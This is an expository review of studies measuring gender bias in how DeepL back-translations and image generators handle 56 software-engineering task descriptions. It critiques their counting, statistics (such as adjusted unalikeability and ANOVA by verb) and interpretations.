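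## The 2023 translation experiment: 56 software tasks and the pronoun that came back

Treude and Hata wanted to measure gender bias at the level of individual tasks. Their data files date from March 2023, and DeepL, the translation service they used, now behaves differently. The experiment still matters because several later studies reused its list of tasks and because its best-known result is easy to misread.

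### The list of tasks

The list came from Masood and colleagues, who had surveyed research on what software developers do and sorted example activities into 14 sub-categories. Treude and Hata split any example that named two activities, such as "Assigning GitHub issue or reviewing pull request", into two tasks. (GitHub is a site where developers store and discuss code, an issue is a reported problem or request, and a pull request is a proposed change to a project.) They ended up with 56 short descriptions, such as "fixes bugs" and "writes emails".

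The list doesn't reflect how much time developers spend on each activity. Four of the descriptions concern browsing, and "fixes bugs" and "fixes defects" are nearly the same task. Others, such as "plans" and "learns", are very vague. The list also leaves out most of what researchers call office housework, such as taking notes or organising parties. The closest items are "performs administrative tasks" and "performs support tasks".

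Treude and Hata began every description with "As a software engineer, she". Without this opening, some descriptions would lose their technical meaning. "Accepts changes", for example, could describe someone's attitude to life. They tried several versions and chose this one because it came back from translation unchanged. Barclay and Sami later tried leaving out the opening and got short, ungrammatical fragments, often with no pronoun at all.

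The opening may not have completely fixed the meaning of the words that followed. Barclay and Sami point out that many of these words may have appeared in the model's training text in a more general sense. If so, a pronoun that often occurs near "tests" in writing about schools or medicine could affect the translation of a sentence about software.

### Into Finnish and back

*Back-translation* means translating a sentence into another language and then back, to see what the system changes. In Barclay and Sami's example, DeepL translated the sentence about support tasks into Finnish as "Ohjelmistoinsinöörinä hän hoitaa tukitehtäviä", and then back into English as "As a software engineer, he takes care of support tasks."

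The original "she" disappears in the Finnish, where *hän* doesn't show gender. When translating back into English, DeepL could have avoided choosing a gender by writing "they", but it nearly always used "he", "she" or a combination such as "he/she".

The verb also changed, from "performs" to "takes care of". The pronoun therefore reflects the Finnish wording and its English translation, which may differ slightly from the description on the list.

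Treude and Hata chose DeepL partly because other tools had safeguards that would have hidden the effect. Google Translate offered both a feminine and a masculine translation, and ChatGPT added disclaimers. Using a system without such safeguards is reasonable for studying what a model has learned, but the results don't show what users of the other tools would have seen.

### One sentence at a time, or all 56 together

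When Treude and Hata gave DeepL one sentence at a time, "she" always came back as "he", whatever the task. They don't explain why, but the most likely reason is that "he" was the most probable pronoun for every task, sometimes only slightly, and DeepL always picked the most probable wording.

The pronouns began to vary when Treude and Hata put several sentences in the same input. A translation model uses the surrounding text, so neighbouring sentences can change which pronoun is most probable. The researchers therefore submitted the whole list 100 times, shuffling it each time so that no task always had the same neighbours. This produced 5,600 translations.

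The percentages show how often the pronoun came back as "he" when a sentence was translated alongside 55 others about a software engineer, so they are a less direct measure of gender association than they might seem. If the researchers had kept to single sentences, every task would have scored 100 per cent, with no differences to report.

With a hundred runs, chance also affects the scores. For a task that scores about 50 per cent, another 100 shuffles could give a result ten points higher or lower. The difference between setting up infrastructure (47 per cent) and asking coworkers (52 per cent) is therefore too small to interpret, but helping others (91 per cent) scores too far above both for chance to explain.

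### What came back

DeepL used "he" in 4,490 of the 5,600 translations, or 80.2 per cent. It used "he/she" or "he or she" in another 19.3 per cent and "she" in only four translations. The remaining 28 had none of these forms.

| Task | "He" | "He/she" or "he or she" | "She" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicits requirements | 6 | 94 | 0 |
| Performs support tasks | 49 | 50 | 0 |
| Asks coworkers | 52 | 48 | 0 |
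| Mentors others | 74 | 26 | 0 |
| Helps others | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Tests | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Eliciting requirements means finding out what the software needs to do, usually by talking to the people who will use it or pay for it. This task had by far the lowest share of "he", and the first half of the paper's title, *She Elicits Requirements and He Tests*, refers to it. But in the published results, DeepL never translated that sentence with "she". It wrote "he/she" 51 times and "he or she" 43 times, although when Barclay and Sami recounted the data, they counted those 43 cases as "she".

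The four translations with "she" came from other tasks. Two were about assigning GitHub issues, one about storing design versions, and one about managing development branches. None of these tasks is obviously feminine, and four cases in 5,600 are too few to interpret.

### Counting "he/she"

For each task, Treude and Hata compared "he" with all other pronouns combined, so "he/she", which names both a man and a woman, counted against "he". Barclay and Sami call this calculation unbalanced and credit an earlier study of images, *A case study of fairness in generated images of Large Language Models* (Sami, Sami and Barclay, 2023), with identifying and correcting the problem.

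One simple correction is to count each combined form as half male and half female. The male share then rises from 6 to 53 per cent for eliciting requirements and from 52 to 76 per cent for asking coworkers, while testing stays at 100 per cent. Across all the translations, it rises from about 80 to 90 per cent.

The correction hardly changes the order of the tasks, but it leaves none of them on the female side of the scale. The corrected percentages run from an even split to entirely male, whereas the original ones seemed to start at almost entirely female. This interpretation still assumes that every "he" refers to a man, although "he" can also refer to a person of any gender.

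The combined forms may also reflect a style of writing. Job descriptions and manuals often use "he/she" and formal phrases like "elicits requirements", so a model could learn to pair the two without learning anything about who elicits requirements. Treude and Hata left the combined forms for future research.

Punctuation may also have influenced the pronoun, with a slash in the task description making a slash in the translation more likely. DeepL translated "estimates tasks/projects" with "he/she" 61 times and never with "he or she", and the description had the second-lowest share of "he", at 39 per cent. The three other descriptions that contain a slash were never translated with "he or she" either. But the slash can't fully explain the low share of "he", because two of those three were translated with "he" more than 80 per cent of the time.

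### Whether communication draws "she"

Treude and Hata suggest that the model links "she" with communication. Their main example is the contrast between eliciting requirements (6 per cent "he") and classifying them (88 per cent). Eliciting requirements may involve talking to customers, while someone can classify them alone. They add that other communication tasks, such as mentoring and having meetings, fit the pattern.

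Those two examples give little support. Mentoring came back with "he" 74 per cent of the time, slightly below the overall 80 per cent, but meetings did so 83 per cent of the time. Networking was at 88 per cent and writing emails at 98 per cent. The three tasks that involve providing comments ranged from 89 to 100 per cent, and Treude and Hata report that this group had the strongest association with "he".

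Eleven of the 56 descriptions clearly involve dealing with other people: eliciting requirements, asking coworkers, training users, mentoring, helping, networking, having meetings, writing emails and the three kinds of commenting. DeepL used "he" in 76 per cent of the translations of these tasks, compared with 81 per cent for the other 45. The whole difference is due to eliciting requirements, without which the figure for communication tasks rises to 83 per cent.

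The result for helping others is hard to explain by stereotypes about women. Helpfulness is a communal trait that people associate with women, yet the sentence about helping others came back with "he" in 91 of 100 translations, compared with only 52 for the sentence about asking coworkers. Both tasks involve talking to colleagues and differ mainly in who has the knowledge. A stereotype of men as experts would fit that contrast, but it would be an after-the-fact explanation for a single pair of tasks.

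The suggestion fits the results better if it is limited to tasks involving direct contact with customers or users. Eliciting requirements, performing support tasks and training users can all involve such contact, and all three are among the eleven tasks with the lowest shares of "he". However, two of the three begin with the verb "performs", as do three others among the eleven: infrastructure setup (47 per cent), personal debugging (57 per cent) and administrative tasks (58 per cent). Setting up servers and debugging one's own code involve little contact with customers, so the low shares could come from the verb.

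### How much depends on the wording

Treude and Hata acknowledge that the results depend on the exact phrasing, so they kept as close as they could to Masood and colleagues' wording. Their results suggest that phrasing has a large effect. "Submits changes" came back with "he" 51 per cent of the time and "submits pull requests" 87 per cent, even though submitting a pull request is a way of submitting changes on GitHub.

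Treude and Hata report that accepting changes is more strongly associated with "he" (88 per cent) than submitting them (51 per cent). The order reverses when the descriptions mention pull requests, with 80 per cent for reviewing them and 87 per cent for submitting them, so these figures don't show a consistent link between "he" and the authority to approve work.

Debugging is similar. "Performs personal debugging" scored 57 per cent and "fixes bugs" 82 per cent, though a developer who debugs code is usually trying to fix a bug. When two phrases for much the same work differ this much, it is hard to treat any single percentage as the gender association of a task.

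Grouping the tasks doesn't solve the problem, because scores can vary widely within a group. The three tasks about requirements have the lowest average of Masood and colleagues' 14 sub-categories, about 44 per cent, but their individual scores are 6, 39 and 88 per cent.

Treude and Hata could have tested the effect of wording by describing each task in several ways and comparing the results. They list other phrasings among their plans for future work. Until someone tests these for the whole list, the safest conclusion is that DeepL strongly favoured "he" for software engineers and that some sentences weakened this tendency, for reasons that are much less clear.

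### Who actually tests software

The translations support the second half of the title, "He Tests", more strongly than the first, but the second half fits less well with research on employment. *Hiring and Intra-occupational Gender Segregation in Software Engineering* (2021), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, used data from an online recruiting platform and a survey. It found that women made up a much larger share of people hired for quality assurance, which includes testing, than of people hired for other software specialities.

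If DeepL's pronouns followed the division of work within software, testing should have had one of the lower shares of "he". Instead, its share was 100%. The expectation holds even if most testers are men, because it depends on how testing compares with other software work. A model could still write "he" every time if men were the majority in every speciality, but then its pronouns wouldn't reflect the differences between specialities.

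One weakness of the comparison is that a job in testing isn't the same as the task of testing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* lists 72,000 software quality assurance analysts and testers and 2.25 million software developers for 2025, or about 31 developers for every tester. Developers commonly test their own code, so specialists may do only a small part of all testing. The sentence that DeepL translated was also about a "software engineer" who tests, which sounds more like a developer than a quality assurance analyst.

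The hiring study found that quality assurance jobs paid less than other software jobs and that people saw them as lower in status. Employers also penalised candidates with a quality assurance background who applied for jobs in higher-status specialities. That resembles McKenna's warning about women who become experts in work that does nothing for their chances of promotion. Yet DeepL wrote "he" every time for quality assurance work, so a masculine pronoun does not show that a task is well rewarded.

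Quality assurance doesn't fully fit McKenna's account. She described managers and colleagues repeatedly giving women certain tasks, but in the hiring data the gap arose largely because women were more likely to apply for these jobs. The difference in applications was smaller among candidates with stronger educational credentials. The study interprets this as consistent with the idea that relevant achievements reduce gender differences in how competent people feel and whether they think they belong in the field.

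Treude and Hata sensibly recommend that software teams avoid reinforcing stereotypes when they assign roles, but a manager can't learn from the translations which roles need attention. A team that relied on the translations might watch for women doing too much requirements work and overlook the women who do most of its testing.

### The same tasks as pictures

Sami and colleagues gave the same 56 tasks to DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. They produced 20 images of each task with the words "As a Software Engineer" in the prompt and 20 without. They also produced 40 images of administrative tasks, which they describe as female-dominant, bringing the total to 2,280. OpenAI had recently announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population, and the researchers wanted to see whether it worked for these tasks.

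With the job title in the prompt, only 2 per cent of the images had a woman as the main figure. For 45 of the 56 tasks, every main figure was a man. Without the job title, women outnumbered men for only two tasks, "provide comments on project milestones" and "provide enhancements". DeepL had used "he" in 89 and 92 per cent of its translations of these tasks, so the least male tasks in the images were not the least male in the translations. Neither was an administrative task, despite the researchers' description.

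Pictures avoid the ambiguity of "he", which a writer may use for someone of unknown gender. But a picture of one person has no equivalent of "he/she", so an even balance can only show up across many pictures.

Fadahunsi, d'Aloisio and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Generative Models Draw a Software Engineer?*, repeated the exercise with three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator. For each task, each version produced 20 portraits from prompts containing "a software engineer that" and 20 from prompts containing "a person that", for a total of 6,720 images. A separate model labelled each figure as male or female. Two of the researchers labelled 534 of the images by hand, and the model's labels were right at least 97 per cent of the time for every version and prompt.

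The score for each task is the absolute difference between the proportions of male and female images, from 0 for equal numbers to 1 for images all of one gender. With "software engineer" in the prompt, the three versions had overall scores between 0.96 and 1.00 because almost all the images showed men. Eliciting requirements and testing both scored 1.00 in all three versions, so the images did not show the contrast in the 2023 title.

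The tasks differed more when the prompt mentioned only "a person":

| Task | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | "He" in DeepL, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicits requirements | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 6% |
| Performs support tasks | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 49% |
| Asks coworkers | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 52% |
| Mentors others | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 74% |
| Helps others | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 91% |
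| Tests | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 100% |

Stable Diffusion 2 comes closest to the translations, with a score near zero for eliciting requirements and a high score for testing. In the other two versions, the two tasks have identical scores. Helping others had a much stronger association with "he" in DeepL than asking coworkers did, but asking coworkers has the more lopsided score in all three image generators. Only support tasks are consistently near the balanced end of both measures.

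The scores also don't show which gender was more common. A score of 0.30 could mean 65 per cent men or 65 per cent women. The 56 task scores for Stable Diffusion 3 average about 0.71, but its score for all the images together is 0.59. The two figures would be equal if every task had produced more men than women, so some tasks must have produced more women. The published scores don't identify those tasks.

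Newer image generators still show mostly men in software work. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 on prompts about such work, with ten images per prompt and 500 in total. Most of the single-person images showed men. The imbalance was strong in both models, at 0.64 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompts about databases and individual programming produced mainly images of men, while prompts about user interfaces produced relatively more images of women.

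## The 2024 repeat in five languages: the objection to a two-way label

Treude and Hata warned that results from a single language might not be representative. In 2024, Barclay and Sami published a repeat of Treude and Hata's 2023 experiment that used Finnish again and added Estonian, Hungarian, Turkish and Indonesian. These five were the only languages DeepL offered with suitable third-person pronouns. The procedure was otherwise the same, with 5,600 translations for each language, or 28,000 in all.

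| Pronoun in the English | Finnish | Estonian | Hungarian | Turkish | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He" | 4,540 | 3,030 | 325 | 38 | 5,595 |
| "He/she" or "he or she" | 1,047 | 2,352 | 342 | 454 | 4 |
| "She" | 3 | 186 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| "You" | 2 | 0 | 712 | 753 | 0 |
| No pronoun | 6 | 32 | 4,215 | 4,353 | 0 |

(Three translations are missing from the table: two with "they" from Finnish and one with "it" from Turkish.)

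Every original sentence contained "she", but only 197 of the 28,000 translations back into English did, and 186 of those came from Estonian. The results for the different languages otherwise had little in common. Hungarian and Turkish verb endings show the person, so speakers usually leave the pronoun out, and DeepL often left it out of the English too. Translations from Indonesian used "he" almost every time.

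Barclay and Sami group Finnish with Estonian, and Hungarian with Turkish, leaving Indonesian on its own. The Hungarian and Turkish results are less alike than this grouping suggests. The Hungarian results had about as many uses of "he" as of the combined forms, while the Turkish results had twelve combined forms for every "he".

Among the translations that used "he", "she" or a combination, the share of "he" was 8 per cent for Turkish, 48 for Hungarian, 54 for Estonian, 81 for Finnish and almost 100 for Indonesian. The Turkish and Hungarian figures come from about a tenth of the translations, and a few tasks may have supplied most of them. But the Finnish and Estonian figures, which cover nearly all the translations, still differ by 27 points. A researcher who had started with Indonesian would have found no differences between tasks.

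### The objection to pink tasks

To find patterns in the results, Barclay and Sami needed to group the sentences. They could have used Masood and colleagues' categories, but they wanted a method that would also work outside software. They considered scoring the words as positive or negative, but the standard dictionaries for this contain too few software terms. They then considered the idea of pink tasks and rejected it in one sentence, because it "offers only a binary classification" and "seems somewhat subjectively defined". They don't develop either objection, and the two are easy to confuse.

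Sorting tasks into two groups loses information about degree. Each part of McKenna's definition can be more or less true of a task. For example, a deadline can be tight or loose, and a task can teach a person a little or a lot. Someone who labels a task as pink has to choose a cutoff for how little development it offers, and the label doesn't record how close the task was to that cutoff. This matters when the label is used to explain results that vary as widely as those from 2023, which ranged from 6 to 100 per cent "he".

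A pink label also doesn't define the tasks without it, which could be prestigious or could be dull work that men usually do. Treating them all as masculine adds a claim that isn't in the 2011 definition.

Two groups are enough for some purposes. A manager checking whether one person is getting all the thankless work needs only a yes or no for each task, as long as everyone agrees on the answers.

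The charge of subjectivity is about whether people would agree on the labels, which doesn't depend on how many groups there are. Anyone can apply the binary label "contains the verb 'performs'" in the same way, whereas a ten-point score for femininity could depend heavily on who gives it. Researchers can measure agreement by having several people label the list separately, as Garcia and colleagues did with some of their chat messages. Barclay and Sami didn't do this for pink tasks, so their objection is an impression, though a reasonable one.

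### Labelling the same list twice

An invented example shows how much the choice of criterion can matter. Suppose two people pick out the pink tasks from the list of 56. One looks for work with people, following the supposed feminine competencies that Garcia and colleagues mentioned. The other looks for background upkeep, which is closer to McKenna's warning about behind-the-scenes work. The percentages are from Treude and Hata's published results for Finnish.

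| Criterion | Tasks labelled pink | Average "he" | Average "he", all other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing with people | Eliciting requirements, asking coworkers, training users, mentoring, having meetings, networking, helping others | 65% | 82% |
| Background upkeep | Support, reports, administration, archiving, documentation, user documentation | 66% | 82% |

Either person could report that DeepL uses "he" less often for pink tasks, by about 16 or 17 percentage points, even though each has put all of the other's pink tasks in the opposite group.

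Percentage agreement, the usual measure, could hide this. The two people agree on 43 of the 56 tasks, or 77 per cent, but all 43 are tasks that neither of them chose. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard score for agreement between two labellers, corrects for matches expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Here it is −0.13, slightly worse than chance.

A few tasks produce most of the difference in both rows. Leaving out eliciting requirements raises the average for dealing with people from 65 to 75 per cent. In the upkeep group, support tasks (49 per cent) and administrative tasks (58 per cent) lower the average, and the other four average about 72 per cent.

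People could disagree about which tasks meet even this one criterion. A broader reading of "dealing with people" would add writing emails and the three commenting tasks, which raises the average to 76 per cent. A reading closer to Garcia and colleagues' findings would also add planning and assigning issues, since the behaviours they had in mind included leadership and coordination.

Two invented labellers can't show how much real people would disagree. Real labellers might agree quite well with some practice and written instructions specifying which criterion to use.

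### Whether "he" has to mean a man

Barclay and Sami also question how earlier researchers interpreted the pronouns. English writers have long used *epicene* "he" for a person of any or unknown gender, as in "He who hesitates is lost". They suspect that language models have picked up this usage from older texts, in which case a translation with "he" doesn't necessarily imply a man. Barclay and Sami add that singular "they" hardly ever appeared, and take this as a sign that DeepL's training text lagged behind current usage.

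On this view, only "she" clearly indicates one gender, so counting it might reveal more than counting "he". That is hard to do here because the Finnish results contain only three cases of "she", and the Turkish and Indonesian results contain one each.

Research on readers gives the epicene interpretation only limited support. *What do they mean?*, a systematic review of research on singular "they", summarises an experiment in which people wrote stories after reading a prompt. When the prompt used "he", 17 per cent of the stories were about female characters, compared with 31 per cent for "they" and 77 per cent for "she". So people seldom took "he" to include women. But "they" also led mostly to stories about male characters, so the pronoun only partly explains why so few stories were about women.

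In one of the same experiments, 42 per cent of the stories after "he or she" were about female characters. In the other, 18 per cent were, about the same share as after "he". A correction to the 2023 percentages counts each combined form as half male and half female, which reflects what the words mean but not necessarily how people read them.

Evidence from Dutch gives more support to the gender-neutral use of masculine pronouns. In *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun*, Redl, Frank and colleagues (2021) tracked the eye movements of 120 people reading sentences such as "Everyone was putting on his shoes". They found a male bias only among male readers, and only where the activity had no gender stereotype. In a second experiment, 80 people judged the sentences and showed no sign of a bias.

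Readers can easily take a sentence about everyone as a general statement, though, whereas "As a software engineer, he tests" sounds like it describes one particular engineer. It could be a general statement in a job manual, but most readers would probably picture a particular person, and "he" would be odd for someone known to be a woman.

Translations that mention both a man and a woman avoid the ambiguity. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested six languages without gendered pronouns, including Finnish, Estonian, Turkish and Indonesian. One Turkish item says that Sally and Adam are rivals and then that one of them runs faster, using a pronoun that could refer to either. The English translation "He runs faster" makes Adam the runner.

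In 1,593 items where a stereotype could influence the choice, Google Translate used "he" 75 per cent of the time and "she" 19 per cent, while GPT-4 used "he" 60 per cent and "she" 22 per cent. The GPT-4 model dates from June 2023, so the figures are old, but they are from the same period as the DeepL experiments. The tests did not include DeepL.

The preference also depended on what the sentence was about. Google Translate used "he" about six times as often as "she" in sentences about leadership and about three times as often in sentences about traits that people consider feminine. GPT-4 used "he" about four times as often as "she" in the leadership sentences and about one and a half times as often in the sentences about feminine traits.

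These results show that translation systems favour "he" even when it can only mean a man, but not where the preference comes from. A system trained on a lot of epicene "he" could learn to write "he" more often everywhere, including where it refers to Adam. So the older convention could be a cause of the bias as well as an alternative explanation for it.

The epicene argument is stronger for languages where the masculine form is the grammatical default. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, and found that every system preferred masculine forms for neutral job titles. The study partly connects this with the use of masculine nouns in Spanish and French for people of unspecified gender. But the strength of the preference varied between occupations, and a grammatical rule that applies equally to all of them can't explain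 the variation.

*Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of gendered words in fiction, suggests that the masculine default varies with the subject. When a language model gave neutral terms a gender, it made them masculine about twice as often as feminine. In the science fiction, sentences where the model treated "person" or "people" as masculine tended to involve invention, technical work or groups of people in physical action. If "he" is the default mainly for technical work, it reflects a gender association even when the writer meant it to include women.

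The epicene objection matters less for comparing tasks. It is a good reason not to infer from "he" in 80 per cent of translations that 80 per cent of the imagined engineers are men. But it doesn't explain why one task gets "he" more often than another, unless epicene "he" is more common in writing about some tasks than others.

### Measuring how much the pronoun varies

Barclay and Sami argue that nobody has defined what an unbiased translation would look like. They give the example of veterinary nurses, 97 per cent of whom are women in the United Kingdom. A translator translating a sentence about a veterinary nurse could write "she" 97 times in 100, to match the workforce, or 50 times, to treat both genders equally. Barclay and Sami measured how much the pronoun varied when DeepL translated the same sentence repeatedly, instead of choosing a standard.

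They used the *coefficient of unalikeability*, a score for variation among things that fall into categories instead of having numerical values. Kader and Perry (2007) wrote about it in a journal for statistics teachers. It is the probability that two observations picked at random will differ:

UC = Σ c(xᵢ, xⱼ) ÷ (n² − n), adding up all pairs in which i ≠ j

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the pronouns in two translations of the same sentence, and c is 1 if the pronouns differ and 0 if they are the same. There are n = 100 translations, which give n² − n = 9,900 pairs, counting each pair in both orders.

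The score can't reach 1 with only a few possible pronouns, because some pairs must match. Barclay and Sami counted seven possible outcomes, including no pronoun. Spreading 100 translations over them as evenly as possible gives 0.866, so they divided by that figure to get the *adjusted unalikeability*, or UCA:

UCA = UC ÷ 0.866

For eliciting requirements, the 2023 results were 51 cases of "he/she", 43 of "he or she" and 6 of "he". The number of pairs that differ is 100² − (51² + 43² + 6²), or 5,514. Dividing by 9,900 gives 0.557, and dividing that by 0.866 gives a UCA of about 0.64. For testing, all 100 results were "he", so no pairs differ and the UCA is 0.

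The adjustment contains a small error. Barclay and Sami's counts include eight outcomes, one of them the single "it", which would make the divisor 0.884. Correcting this would lower every score by about 2 per cent without changing the order of the sentences.

### What the score gives up

UCA doesn't require a decision about what "he" means, but only because the score doesn't depend on which pronoun is which. A sentence that always comes back with the same pronoun scores 0, whether that pronoun is "he" or "she". With 97 cases of "she" and three of "he", the veterinary nurse would score about 0.07, and swapping the pronouns would give the same result. Barclay and Sami accept that the score can't identify a specific bias, but say it shows where a model is more sensitive to the choice of pronoun.

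Losing the direction of the association is a serious problem for research on pink tasks, the tasks that people associate with women in particular. A model could link half the list with women and the other half with men as rigidly as possible, and every sentence would still have a UCA of 0. Later studies use scales that keep the direction.

A score of 0 also does not distinguish a stereotype from a deliberately neutral style, because a model that always wrote "one" would have the same UCA as a model that always wrote "he". Zahraei and Emami trained a translation model to use neutral wording when the source gives no clue to gender, and it did so in 93 per cent of the items where a stereotype could influence the choice.

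UCA also counts differences that have nothing to do with gender. "He/she" and "he or she" mean the same thing, but the formula counts them as different pronouns. In the 2023 study's best-known sentence, about eliciting requirements, combining the two leaves 94 cases of one form and 6 of "he". The score then drops from 0.64 to about 0.13, so most of the variation was in spelling.

Missing pronouns have a similar effect in Turkish and Hungarian. If a sentence's 100 translations matched the overall Turkish results, 78 would have no pronoun, 13 would have "you", 8 would have a combined form and 1 would have "he", giving the sentence a UCA of about 0.43. Neither "you" nor a missing pronoun indicates gender, and counting them as one category would lower the score to about 0.19.

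This weakens one of the arguments for UCA. Barclay and Sami found average scores of 0.30 for Finnish, 0.38 for Turkish, 0.40 for Hungarian and 0.52 for Estonian. They suggest that the broadly similar distributions show the score works well across languages. But in Finnish the variation is mainly between "he" and the combined forms, and in Turkish much of it is between "you" and nothing. The most variable Turkish sentence, about asking coworkers, scored 0.888, which requires at least five different outcomes because four can give at most 0.875.

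Their interpretation of high scores as model uncertainty also needs care. In the 2023 experiment, the pronouns varied only when DeepL translated the sentences together, so each sentence would have scored 0 by itself. UCA therefore measures how easily neighbouring sentences change the pronoun. This may well reflect how close the alternatives are in probability, but only indirectly.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) addresses several of these problems. The researchers sampled 128 translations of each sentence directly from a model's probabilities. They translated from English into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian, where the translator usually has to give a mechanic or a farmer a gender. Their main measure accounts for similarity between translations, so near-synonyms add less to the score than they would in UCA.

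They also compared sentences in which the gender was unclear with nearly identical sentences in which a pronoun settled it. A good model should vary the gender more in the unclear sentences, but the Spanish and French models varied it less. For a mechanic referred to as "they" in English, the OPUS-MT models produced only masculine nouns in all four languages, while "she" led to a mixture of masculine and feminine forms in three of them. A low score for an unclear sentence is informative because the matching sentence shows how the model behaves when a pronoun indicates the gender.

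UCA has no such comparison. Every Finnish sentence in the back-translation experiments leaves the gender open, so we cannot tell whether a score of 0.3 is high or low for such a sentence.

### Grouping the tasks by verb

After rejecting pink tasks, Barclay and Sami grouped the sentences by main verb. This avoids both of their objections, because there are many verbs and little room for opinion about which one a sentence contains. The one exception was "reads/reviews code", which they counted under "read". They expected sentences with the same verb to have something in common, as writing an email and writing documentation do.

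The 56 sentences contain 37 different verbs, of which only nine appear more than once. Those nine cover 28 sentences, so the other 28 drop out. Barclay and Sami also left out Indonesian, which had almost no variation to explain.

They tested the groups with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the differences between groups with the differences within them. A high F-value means that scores differ much more between verbs than among sentences with the same verb.

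| Language | F-value | p-value | Most variable verb (mean UCA) | Least variable verb (mean UCA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 7.516 | 0.0002 | Perform (0.615) | Produce (0.098) |
| Estonian | 4.267 | 0.0045 | Submit (0.648) | Edit (0.185) |
| Turkish | 3.102 | 0.0204 | Browse (0.629) | Read (0.083) |
| Hungarian | 2.188 | 0.0771 | Fix (0.555) | Write (0.152) |

Three of the four p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Barclay and Sami conclude that the verb probably drives the variation. A simple correction for running four tests lowers the threshold to 0.0125. The Finnish and Estonian results would still be significant at that level, but the Turkish one would not.

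The effect seems to come from one unusual verb in each language. When Barclay and Sami compared the verbs two at a time, they found five significant differences in Finnish, all involving "perform", and five in Estonian, all involving "edit", which appears in only two sentences. In Turkish, only "read" and "browse" differed significantly from each other.

How variable a verb is also differs between languages. Barclay and Sami write that "submit" is the most variable verb in both Finnish and Estonian, but in their own figures the most variable Finnish verb is "perform", with "submit" well behind at 0.446. "Write" has the lowest score in Hungarian and the second highest in Estonian. If the English verb carried a fixed amount of uncertainty about gender, its scores should be more consistent across languages.

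Part of the reason may be that DeepL assigns the pronoun without access to the original English verb. Different kinds of performing may need different Finnish verbs, so a group that shares one verb in English could have several in the Finnish text that DeepL translates back.

The formal phrasing of the "performs" sentences, rather than the verb itself, might also encourage "he/she". All five pair the vague verb with a formal noun phrase, such as "infrastructure setup" or "user training". If the phrasing is responsible, a plainer description of the same work would lose the effect even if it kept the verb. Barclay and Sami say the list wasn't designed for this analysis and propose a new experiment in which each verb appears equally often and in more contexts.

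In a separate comparison, they listed the sentences that varied most and least across the four languages. The eight most variable included training users, asking coworkers, having meetings, submitting changes and storing design versions. The four least variable were restructuring code, reading changes, reading artifacts and writing artifacts. They say several of the most variable sentences suggest administrative activities, and they describe the least variable as "more definitive". Those descriptions are at least as subjective as "pink", and someone else might classify storing design versions as technical work.

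Grouping tasks by verb is easier to repeat than sorting them into pink and not pink, but a verb doesn't indicate who gets the work or what they gain from it. "Writes" covers both an email that nobody will remember and a design document that could make someone's reputation.

### Whether DeepL changed in 2023

Barclay and Sami compared three sets of Finnish results: Treude and Hata's from March 2023, their own from an early repeat in June, and the main set from October. By their count, DeepL switched from "she" to "he or she" between June and October. They suggest that the company had added a rule to reduce bias.

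Treude and Hata's published table doesn't fit that account. It covers the same March translations, but most of what Barclay and Sami counted as "she" appears there as "he or she".

| Pronoun | March, as Treude and Hata published it | March, as Barclay and Sami counted it | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He" | 4,490 | 4,490 | 4,491 | 4,540 |
| "He/she" | 842 | 842 | 849 | 813 |
| "He or she" | 236 | 0 | 0 | 234 |
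| "She" | 4 | 240 | 244 | 3 |
| Anything else | 28 | 28 | 16 | 10 |

The two versions of the March results agree on all the other lines, and 236 plus 4 is 240. The 43 disputed translations of the sentence about eliciting requirements are among the 236 that Treude and Hata list as "he or she".

The simplest explanation is that Barclay and Sami counted "he or she" as "she" in the two earlier sets, but counted them separately for the October set. If DeepL had begun to write "he or she" only after June, Treude and Hata could not have found 236 cases in March. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if that change produced almost exactly the numbers they had already published.

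A minor programming error could have caused this. Barclay and Sami used a script to extract the pronoun from each translation. If the script split sentences at the spaces, it would keep "he/she" whole but break "he or she" into three words, and it might then record only "she". This explanation is a guess, but the arithmetic still indicates a difference in counting.

Such an error would barely change UCA. The formula depends on the number of translations in each category, not the categories' names, so renaming all the cases of "he or she" changes nothing. The score changes only if a sentence has both "she" and "he or she" and the count merges them. March had only four real cases of "she", so the effect is tiny. Merging two cases of "she" with twenty of "he or she" in one sentence would lower its score by less than 0.01. The UCA scores calculated from Treude and Hata's published table have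 a median of 0.277, a mean of 0.313 and a maximum of 0.7225, which match the figures Barclay and Sami give for their own count.

Barclay and Sami present this stability as an advantage of UCA. The March and October scores for individual sentences correlated at 0.936, while the counts of "she" correlated at only 0.087. They conclude that UCA is robust even when a translation system changes its behaviour. But if the system didn't change, the second correlation is between a count that was mostly "he or she" and a count of three real cases of "she", so its low value is not evidence against counting pronouns.

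The high correlation for UCA still shows that DeepL treated the 56 sentences in much the same way seven months later. The total for "he" was also stable, rising by only 50 in 5,600. Treude and Hata hadn't established that their results were repeatable, but they were, at least for Finnish.

Both pairs of researchers have deposited their data on Zenodo, a public archive. If the March files contain the full translations, searching them for "he or she" would settle the matter.

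## The 2026 team-building experiment: who gets which task, and people outside "he" and "she"

The translation experiments tested only which pronoun a system writes. Parziale and colleagues came closer to testing who gets which work by asking language models to build software teams from real people's profiles and give each member a task. They used the same 56 tasks, and some candidates used pronouns other than "he" or "she".

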